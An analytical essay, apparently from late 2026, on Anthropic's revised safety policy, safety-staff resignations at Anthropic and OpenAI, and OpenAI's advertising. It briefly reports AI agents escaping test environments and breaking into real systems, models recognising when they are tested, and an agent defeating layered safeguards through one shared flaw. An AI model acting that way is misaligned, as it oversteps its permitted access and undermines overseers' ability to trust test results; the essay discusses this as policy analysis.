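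In the new policy, Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument is part of the company's broader case for staying at the frontier. Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent. Its decision not to do this counts in its favor, because outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice.

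In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gave a longer and more candid defense. He had helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the new version. He thought the old policy implied protecting models from state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years. In his view, Anthropic could do that so soon only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected rivals to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and the public to see it as a false alarm.

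Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause or slowdown, so he felt "enormous" pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, his account is a good reason to change the policy, and for outsiders to be cautious about conclusions the company reached under the old one.

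### What the critics objected to

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that under the old pledge, if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Futurism compared the change to OpenAI's drift from its founding principles. It also quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

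Karnofsky raises and answers several more objections. Anthropic's moving first may encourage other labs to abandon their own commitments. Regulators may conclude that companies don't mean what they say about what safety requires. And Anthropic could have published its new reports and goals while keeping the old promise until the last possible moment, in case the hard safeguards turned out to be achievable.

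He replies that no frontier lab was going to pause significantly on its own because of such a policy, so regulators would be learning something true. He adds that waiting until the promise became inconvenient would have set a worse example than revising it early. He argues against keeping both because teams need to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low.

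Karnofsky's strongest evidence for the old policy may help the critics. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because meeting the standard required many busy departments to cooperate. If the threat of having to stop produced that effort, removing the threat could weaken the next effort. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and that embarrassment will still motivate people, but he admits this is an open question.

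Most of this is a strategic disagreement about what one company's pause would achieve. Critics who expect a pause to alarm governments will want Anthropic to be bound to it, while those who expect it to let a careless rival take the lead won't. Whether Anthropic broke its word is a separate question, because even an unwise promise can be broken.

### When changing a commitment breaks a promise

A lab can best defend replacing a published commitment if it had reserved the right to do so, had not already broken the commitment, and gave fair notice, and if nobody had relied on the old wording. Anthropic's record on these points is mixed.

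Anthropic clearly has the right to amend the policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic had also revised the policy several times before, so anyone who followed it closely knew that its terms could loosen. In October 2024, for example, the company disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months.

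The separate exception for careless rivals doesn't justify the change, because Anthropic did not invoke it. The exception applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation in which one developer paused while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen". It instead used its general power to amend the policy, and so avoided having to declare that AI systems, including its own, were already dangerous.

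It is harder to establish whether the old policy already required a pause. On February 10, the day after Sharma left, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. But crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of a misaligned model to acceptable levels, and the company would not have had to pause if it had both.

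The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was the one likely to force a pause. Anthropic defined it as compressing two average years of AI progress into one. It estimated that hardware, better algorithms and later refinements had multiplied effective computing power by about 4.2, 2.8 and 3 a year, or 35 together. Two years at that rate would multiply it by 35², or roughly 1,000. That figure is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic called the factor for later refinements an informal estimate and nobody can directly measure a model's effect on the pace of research. There is no public evidence that any model had crossed this threshold in February 2026. Capability forecasts from that winter would show how soon Anthropic expected one to do so.

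An earlier and much smaller revision came at a more suspicious time. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but relaxing a requirement just as it takes effect needs more explanation than relaxing it well in advance.

Anthropic gave very little notice of version 3.0. The old policy required the company to publish changes before they took effect, and Anthropic dated both the announcement and the new policy February 24. Publishing the text a few hours early would have satisfied that requirement, but outsiders had no time to object. The new policy explicitly allows same-day publication.

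Governments have the best-documented claim to have relied on the policy. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the policy helped satisfy voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Officials who accepted the policy on that basis can reasonably ask whether the new version still satisfies those commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and Anthropic itself both say that such policies also informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But according to Anthropic, those laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it still does.

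Staff may have relied on the promise too. A researcher who believed Anthropic would stop if necessary might have turned down a job elsewhere, just as OpenAI's compute pledge may have attracted people despite its ambiguous wording. Offer letters or recruiting messages that mentioned the pause would support this. Customers have a weaker claim, because a pause could have kept them from getting better models, although some may have chosen Anthropic for its caution.

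The case that Anthropic broke its promise rests on how it described the policy. It called the policy a "public commitment", and GovAI also reads the first version as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commitment to stop is valuable mainly because it still applies when stopping is difficult, so withdrawing it once that difficulty becomes apparent defeats its purpose. If Anthropic's power to amend the policy was broad enough to permit this, it should not have called the policy a commitment so prominently.

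In Anthropic's defense, the company had openly said that it could change the policy it promised to follow, and it used the stated procedure to do so. It published its reasons and kept the old versions online. Nobody has identified a model that it trained or released in breach of the old rule. Karnofsky adds that revising the policy took about a year of effort, so the company could not change it at will.

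The public evidence favors the second answer because, as far as is publicly known, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. People who relied on the promise still have a fair complaint, which would be much stronger if internal records showed that the company expected to cross a higher threshold within weeks. Anthropic also behaved better than OpenAI did over its compute pledge, which is still on OpenAI's website with no note of a change. Anthropic's openness is a good answer to a charge of deception, but it doesn't compensate anyone who took a job because of the old wording.

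### Reading the policy change into the letter

People began linking Sharma's letter to other events almost immediately. NDTV reported his resignation alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and talks to raise money at a $350 billion valuation. It also quoted a social media user's theory that safety staff leave when the pressure to scale "wins enough internal battles". People also linked the letter to Anthropic's report, published on February 10, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described how the report and the letter became a single story, and observed that Sharma "does not accuse".

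The new safety policy matches the letter even more closely. It concerns values and competitive pressure, and Sharma worked on the safeguards it governs. One of his two confidential documents has "Ambiguous" in its title, and Anthropic blamed a "zone of ambiguity" for the failure of its old approach. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for a year and had received private comments on previews, so Sharma could have seen a draft.

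None of this is evidence of why he left. He didn't give the policy as a reason, and nobody has shown that he read a draft or what he thought of it. He might have resigned in protest at the revision, supported it, or paid it little attention, and the letter is compatible with all three.

The timing of Sharma's resignation doesn't help show a hidden motive, because something is nearly always happening at a busy AI company. By August, Anthropic (2026) had listed further versions of the policy and another Risk Report. Its logs include at least eight dated updates between February 10 and August 14. Someone who resigned on a random day from February 9 to August 14 would more likely than not have left within the 15 days before an update. Most of these updates were much smaller than version 3.0, but someone looking for a hidden motive afterwards could have cited almost any of them.

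The same method can produce a story favorable to Anthropic. Sharma was proud of his work on internal transparency, and that same February the company expanded the ways staff could report breaches of the safety policy. A sympathetic reader could conclude that he left after winning the argument, but this conclusion has as little support as the unfavorable one.

The letter also doesn't clear Anthropic. Sharma was saying goodbye to colleagues he liked, and people seldom list grievances in such letters. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses makes his silence somewhat more informative than that of former OpenAI staff who stood to lose their equity. But he says that confidentiality agreements cover the documents in which he was more specific, so readers can't conclude from the letter's lack of detail that he had no details to give.

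Karnofsky describes one concrete pressure inside Anthropic, which affects its risk assessments. His account makes Sharma's general remark more believable, although Sharma may have had something else in mind. Anthropic could settle much of the uncertainty by letting Sharma publish the two documents with the sensitive passages removed.

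## Jacob Coxon and Zoë Hitzig on where their companies were heading

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the same day Sharma left Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic seven months later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted Hitzig's warning about something "real and imminent" with Sharma's vague one. Coxon was also more direct than Sharma. But he and Hitzig both worried mainly about what their companies would do later. Coxon expected competition to make Anthropic cut corners on safety, and Hitzig expected advertising revenue to make OpenAI override its own rules. Both made forecast claims, meaning they predicted that pressure would lead a lab to misbehave without saying that it already had.

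### What Coxon wrote

Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Both are judgements about culture, and the contrast doesn't clearly favor Anthropic, because someone who understands a danger and goes ahead has less excuse than someone who hasn't thought about it.

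Coxon called joining this race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

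Almost all of this is strategic disagreement, though one of Coxon's posts comes closer to alleging deception. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people "express fear privately". This would be deception if they told reporters the risk was small while believing it was large, but not if they only adopted a calm tone. Coxon named no one and gave no public or private statements to compare, so his post doesn't establish which they did. He also said in an interview that serious industry leaders are "on record" as expecting that AI might cause human extinction, so those leaders at least have not hidden the belief.

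### What he had seen at Anthropic

Coxon gave that interview to Axios' *Scoop* the day after his posts. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip some oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

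Coxon had publicized what Anthropic's staff believed and where he thought the company was heading, but Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. The word usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, so a reader who saw only the headline would assume that he had exposed some at Anthropic.

By his own account, Coxon had also worked at Anthropic for only four months. That fits his statement that he left two months before his equity would have vested, since Anthropic staff have to wait six months. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, correctly reported that he had spent three years at the two companies combined, but Fortune's headline on the article gave Anthropic all three. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a claim that he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed about two months, and notes that some critics say six weeks.

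Coxon spent only four months in pretraining, which gave him little time to see how Anthropic handles a dangerous release, so his statement that he saw no compromise is weak evidence that there was none. The statement is still useful because it works against his own case and he had no obvious reason to invent it. His forecast depends much less on how long he was there, because it is an argument about incentives. An outsider who knows nothing of Anthropic's internal records can judge it almost as well as he can.

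Coxon left before his equity vested, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. The evidence would be stronger if he had risked equity he already owned, as Kokotajlo did. Coxon criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though he still owns equity in OpenAI, which might have given him a motive to criticize only Anthropic.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Earlier resignations had seldom drawn public support from people still at the company, but Coxon's drew several replies within a day or so. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit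 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

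These replies confirm that senior people at Anthropic hold the fears Coxon attributed to them, but they don't confirm his timing. He wrote that the builders think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is about four years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The replies also don't settle how large the risk is. Hubinger gave a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and The Next Web observed that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

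No one who replied alleged a skipped test or a false statement. Hubinger and Marks saw much the same danger as Coxon, from closer to the safety work and probably for longer, and they stayed. Honest people with the same information can therefore disagree strategically about whether to work at Anthropic. Marks's mention of commercial pressure is the least comfortable part for the company, because wanting to sell products is a weaker reason to take such a risk than wanting to keep worse developers from leading.

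The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning. Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's thread and 1 million for Sharma's letter. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had prepared people for the message, and describes research on cascades, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. This can happen as easily with true warnings as with false ones.

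Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before, warned that large numbers of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. He wanted the industry to slow down without halting model training. paddo points out that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban and thought that no private company should be making the decision.

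### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has long defended its decision to build a technology it fears, and the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls that decision "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Coxon's description of his colleagues' thinking is close to this, so he evidently understood the argument he rejected.

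The bet depends on several premises, and it can fail if any one of them is badly wrong.

*Others would build it anyway.* The events of September 2026 are mixed evidence for this premise. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading labs with the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching a global agreement that included China. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had already asked the US government in July to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. So rivals may be more willing to slow down than the premise implies. But President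 Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China, and Grech found no public defense of it from Altman or Musk in the following days. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. The premise still looks more likely true than false, though less certain than it did before the summer.

*Anthropic's presence doesn't speed the race up much.* Nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. A third strong competitor gives OpenAI and Google more reason to hurry, and each lab can cite the others as an excuse. Coxon's remark about paranoia is most relevant to this premise. If staff overestimate how reckless their rivals are, they will accept risks that the real situation doesn't call for, and their rivals will then see a competitor that isn't slowing down.

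*Anthropic is safer in ways that count.* In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's care was not enough to prevent the kind of accident it warns about, though this doesn't show that the two companies are equally careful.

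Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small piece of evidence that being at the frontier gives Anthropic influence. If a company with weak models had made the same proposal, OpenAI would have had less reason to answer it.

Coxon's forecast contradicts the premise that competition won't erode the difference. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which somewhat supports his forecast, although the company made the change openly.

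A calculation with invented percentages shows how the premises interact. If Anthropic leaves the race, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. If it stays and ends up leading, the chance is 10%. If it stays and somebody else leads, the chance is 22%, because the extra competitor made everyone hurry. With a probability *p* of leading, staying gives a risk of 10*p* + 22(1 − *p*), or 22 − 12*p*, which is below 20 whenever *p* is more than one-sixth. If the extra competitor adds 6 points instead of 2, the risk becomes 26 − 16*p*, and Anthropic needs a chance of leading above 37.5%, more than twice as high as before. Anthropic could also lower the risk without leading, by publishing research that its rivals adopt. But people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether Anthropic should stay, because of a modest difference over how much it accelerates its rivals.

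The example also shows that the bet can be right and still leave a terrible risk, since the chance of a catastrophe is 10% even in the best case, with Anthropic in the lead. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how the company built and priced its models and guided its safety policies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). She resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

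Hitzig didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run. She worried about what people had already told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs. They had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. She thought that using this archive to sell advertising could make them easy to manipulate. She argued that Facebook had also promised strong protection for users' data, then weakened it under pressure from its advertising business.

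Hitzig thought that "the first iteration of ads will probably follow" the principles OpenAI had announced. She doubted that later versions would, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes both passages. As alternatives, she suggested subsidizing free users with income from business customers, giving an independent body real power over how the company uses data, or having users control their data through cooperatives.

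In The Decoder's summary, one criticism is that OpenAI already optimizes for measures such as user engagement and has made its chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. OpenAI had promised in January that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a company can try to get more people to return each day without trying to lengthen their visits. OpenAI's internal targets for its product teams would show which it was doing.

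### What has happened to the ads since

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on January 16, commits OpenAI to five principles: ads will serve its mission, ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, conversations will stay private from advertisers, users will have control, and trust will come before revenue. OpenAI also described narrower limits for its test of ads. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) separates these limits from three things that "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users.

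| | At the launch in February 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on ChatGPT's answers | None, as a permanent promise | Same promise |
| Advertisers' access to chats | None, as a permanent promise | Same promise |
| Where ads appear | At the bottom of answers | Also during image generation, in a US test announced in October |
| Ads near health topics | None "during our test" | None in sensitive conversations about personal health, but no general ban |
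| Ads near politics | None "during our test" | None in conversations about political advocacy or campaigning |
| Reach | Adults in the US on the two cheapest tiers | 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers so far |

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put revenue from it at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave the figures for countries and advertisers in October. Hitzig's forecast depends on this kind of growth, because the temptation to bend a rule increases with the money at stake.

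Some of the new products strain the principles without clearly breaching them. Custom audiences, which in online advertising usually let a business aim ads at people on a list it supplies, fit poorly with OpenAI's February pledge of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". OpenAI may have set a minimum size for these lists, which would be a reasonable guardrail. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad. The agent speaks for the business that pays for it, so the promise about ChatGPT's answers holds only if users know whether they are talking to ChatGPT or the agent. OpenAI promised to label image ads clearly and keep them separate from the picture the user asked for, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

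The change to health topics comes closest to a broken promise. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking all ads near medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI still called the program a pilot in a May 7 update. If "test" and "pilot" mean the same thing, the company dropped the limit during the period for which it had promised to keep it. OpenAI could reply that the original test ended when it announced the pilot's "next phase" on March 26, and that it had said from the start that it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its wording supports either reading, much as its compute pledge did.

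Search Engine Journal cites a study by SE Ranking in which ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare, more than ten times the rate in Google's AI Mode. Commercial prompts probably include questions like which electric toothbrush to buy, so this figure doesn't show that ads appear when someone describes a frightening diagnosis. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) still prohibit ads in that situation, and in cases of grief, loneliness and emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

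So OpenAI has loosened the temporary limits but kept the permanent promises on paper. There is no public evidence that advertisers have influenced an answer or read a conversation. But this is only weak evidence that the answers are unaffected, because influence on them would be hard to detect. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted responses to favor one product without access to its training data and methods.

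### When a forecast becomes an accusation

Coxon's forecast would become a claim of corner-cutting if somebody identified a step that Anthropic's rules required, a model for which the company skipped it, and the people who knew. It would become a claim of deception if Anthropic had also told the public that it completed the step. Showing that the company was in a hurry, or that its staff were afraid, would not establish either claim.

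Hitzig's account would become a claim of misconduct if, for example, OpenAI's records showed that it had rewarded a model in training for mentioning advertisers, or had passed on the contents of a user's chats. OpenAI promised never to do either, so it would be breaking its word even if it announced the change openly. It could openly change the rules it described as temporary without breaking its word.

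Companies under pressure can also rewrite a rule instead of breaking it. If Anthropic loosened its safety policy each time the policy became inconvenient, nobody could accuse it of violating the policy, but Coxon would have been largely right about where it was heading. Outsiders judging his forecast should therefore keep a copy of the rules as they stood in September 2026 and compare later conduct with that version as well as the current one.

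It would count against the forecasts if Anthropic delayed a profitable model because a review was unfinished, while a rival was about to release its own, or if OpenAI turned down a lucrative kind of ad because users might confuse it with ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could also ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and check whether it recommends that company more often. They would need to compare the company with similar ones that don't advertise, because OpenAI updates its models for many other reasons. Finding no difference in a large test would be real evidence against Hitzig's fear.

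A lack of reported safety lapses at Anthropic is weaker evidence against Coxon than it seems, because outsiders may not hear of every lapse. Suppose each major release has a 20% chance of involving a skipped safety step if Coxon is right, and a 2% chance if he is wrong. Ten releases without a skipped step would then have a probability of about 11% if he is right (0.8^10) and 82% if he is wrong (0.98^10), which would be strong evidence against him. But if outsiders learn of only one skipped step in five, the probability that they hear of none is about 66% if he is right and 96% if he is wrong, so hearing of none would be only weak evidence against him. Evaluators with an employee's access would uncover more of the lapses, which would make Anthropic's bad behavior easier to catch and its good behavior more convincing.

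Neither Coxon nor Hitzig set a date, so either can always answer that the pressure has not yet grown strong enough. Hitzig's forecast is easier to test, because she said that the first version would probably comply and that later ones might not, and later versions have now begun to appear.

### The objection from imposed risk

Calling Coxon's complaint a strategic disagreement may seem to excuse Anthropic too easily. A decision is strategic partly because the company's own rules entitled someone to make it on its behalf, but those rules can't give anyone the right to risk the lives of people outside the company. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is above 10%, almost all of that risk falls on people who never agreed to it, most of whom have never heard of Anthropic. A chemical company that thought its plant had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the nearest town would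 not escape blame by publishing the estimate and getting its board's approval. On this view, an honest lab could do something far worse than lie about a test, and an outsider who classified its conduct as "strategy" would miss the most serious thing about it.

The objection that "strategic" sounds too mild is correct. Coxon made it himself when he wrote that the decision didn't belong in a private company's Slack. He disputed the company's right to choose at all, as well as the choice it made.

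The best reply is that recklessness and dishonesty are different charges and need different evidence. American criminal law commonly treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who accuses a lab of recklessness in the moral sense has to show that the risk was large, that the lab's leaders knew it, and that nothing justified taking it. Evidence of lying is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a lab can be open about a reckless decision or lie about a test on a model that was never dangerous.

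Hubinger's post makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding its fears, since a senior employee stated them in public and kept his job. But the post is also among the best evidence that people at the company knew how large the risk might be. Classifying Coxon's account as strategic disagreement therefore doesn't clear Anthropic. The question becomes whether the risk was justified, rather than whether there was misconduct such as a forged test report.

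The answer depends on the premises of the bet. In the invented example, a company with an even chance of leading lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16% by staying, so it could argue that it protects people and imposes no extra risk on them. If its presence adds more danger than it removes, that defense fails and the charge of recklessness becomes very strong. To judge this, it would help to know what Anthropic's leaders privately expected their rivals to do if the company slowed down, how seriously they examined the alternatives, and what they did to obtain limits that would bind everyone. Allocation records and testimony about broken rules would add little.

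Every lab can treat the others' conduct as fixed and conclude that its own participation makes little difference or helps. Even if each lab is right, the industry as a whole still runs a risk that no single company accepts responsibility for. Governments are the obvious bodies to decide for the public, and in September 2026 the American president opposed slowing down. His opposition might count as a kind of permission from the people who elected him, but it can't count as consent from the rest of the world.

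## David Robinson's judgement that OpenAI's culture is broken

Less than a month after Coxon's posts, David Robinson quit OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Coxon and Hitzig had mostly predicted what pressure would do to their companies, but Robinson thought the damage at OpenAI had already begun. His main example was from July 2026, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A week later he told an interviewer that OpenAI's "culture is broken", as Simon reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

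Robinson gave reasons for that judgement, and an outsider could check some of them.

### Robinson's work and his essay

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 advanced model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. So he knew what the company's rules required and what it told the public about each model. He may have known less about how securely other teams ran their experiments. He also bears some responsibility for the system he criticized, because he wrote part of it.

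Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company calls this approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches for problems, improves the safeguards and releases the next one. Robinson accepts that this process, which produced ChatGPT, used to work. But according to a Chinese account of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he objects that the method makes periodic failures certain, and that the failures grow as the models become more powerful.

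Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He wants AI labs to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy means having several safeguards against the same danger, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

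Two of his worries are more technical. The industry has not defined alignment, let alone achieved it, and models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. Before labs build much stronger models, he wants them to develop ways to establish that a model will behave safely when nobody is watching. He doubts they will do this without outside pressure.

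Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care. In the passages these outlets reported, he doesn't allege that anyone lied or broke a rule in the framework he had drafted. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's compliance, because he would have been well placed to notice a breach. His essay appeared within days of a separate dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

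### OpenAI's reply and the case for iterative deployment

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

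Most of this is a list of repairs, which suggests that OpenAI accepts something needed repair but doesn't show whether the company had taken reasonable care before July. Only the last assurance contradicts Robinson's conclusion, and he could answer that OpenAI had already failed to manage the agents it had.

The reply, as Constantin gives it, doesn't defend iterative deployment, but there is a serious case for it. Users do things that no tester thinks of, so a company that releases models in small steps finds its mistakes while they still do fairly little harm. A company that waits years and then releases a much stronger model may meet all the surprises at once. Aviation, one of Robinson's examples, became safe partly through trial and error, because investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed and regulators made airlines apply the lessons.

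Robinson's judgement depends on whether a lab learns faster than the stakes rise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lessons from each generation of models cut the number of serious failures in the next by 20%. If the harm from each failure stays the same, total harm also falls by 20% a generation. If the harm from each failure doubles each generation, total harm is multiplied by 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and after five generations it is more than ten times as high, even though the lab has learned something every time. To keep total harm constant, the lab would have to halve the number of failures each generation. Robinson can therefore be right that trial and error used to work and that it no longer does. Trial and error also cannot work for a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

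Robinson's own worries reveal a weakness in the comparison with nuclear power. Engineers know what a reactor must not do, and a reactor doesn't search for ways around its safety systems. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if an agent finds a single flaw that defeats all three once in every 1,000 attempts, the combined system fails about 1,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Nuclear engineers would know to look for such shared flaws, which is a reason to hire them, but their methods might not transfer easily.

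### Four claims inside one judgement

| What Robinson claims | Kind of claim | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from failures has become too dangerous | Strategic disagreement | Past failures, the harm from each, and whether the repairs prevented a repeat |
| He never met a colleague with practical experience in aviation or nuclear safety | Checkable specific | Employment histories, and contracts with outside safety engineers |
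| OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next | Culture judgement | Planned and actual testing dates, and the answers to staff who asked for more time |
| Failures will continue and get worse | Forecast claim | A log of later incidents, graded on a scale that someone outside OpenAI chose beforehand |

Robinson's claim about staff is the easiest to check. He described only the people he had met, so his statement could be true even if OpenAI employed a former reactor engineer. But if such a person had any real influence on safety, Robinson would probably have come across them while drafting the Preparedness Framework. His argument would be much weaker if OpenAI turned out to employ ten former aviation safety engineers. Finding none would confirm his claim, but someone could still argue that their absence matters little because experience with computer security is more relevant.

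Publishing twelve safety reports in 42 months, or one every three and a half months, doesn't necessarily indicate haste, because a large company can prepare several launches in parallel without rushing any of them. A better measure would be how often a team asked for more time and got it.

There is one public example in OpenAI's favor. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved the launch of a new Astra model because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. A company that always put the launch date first would not have done that. But the decision came more than two and a half months after the break-in, while the press and the state of California were watching closely, so it is weaker evidence about how OpenAI behaved before July.

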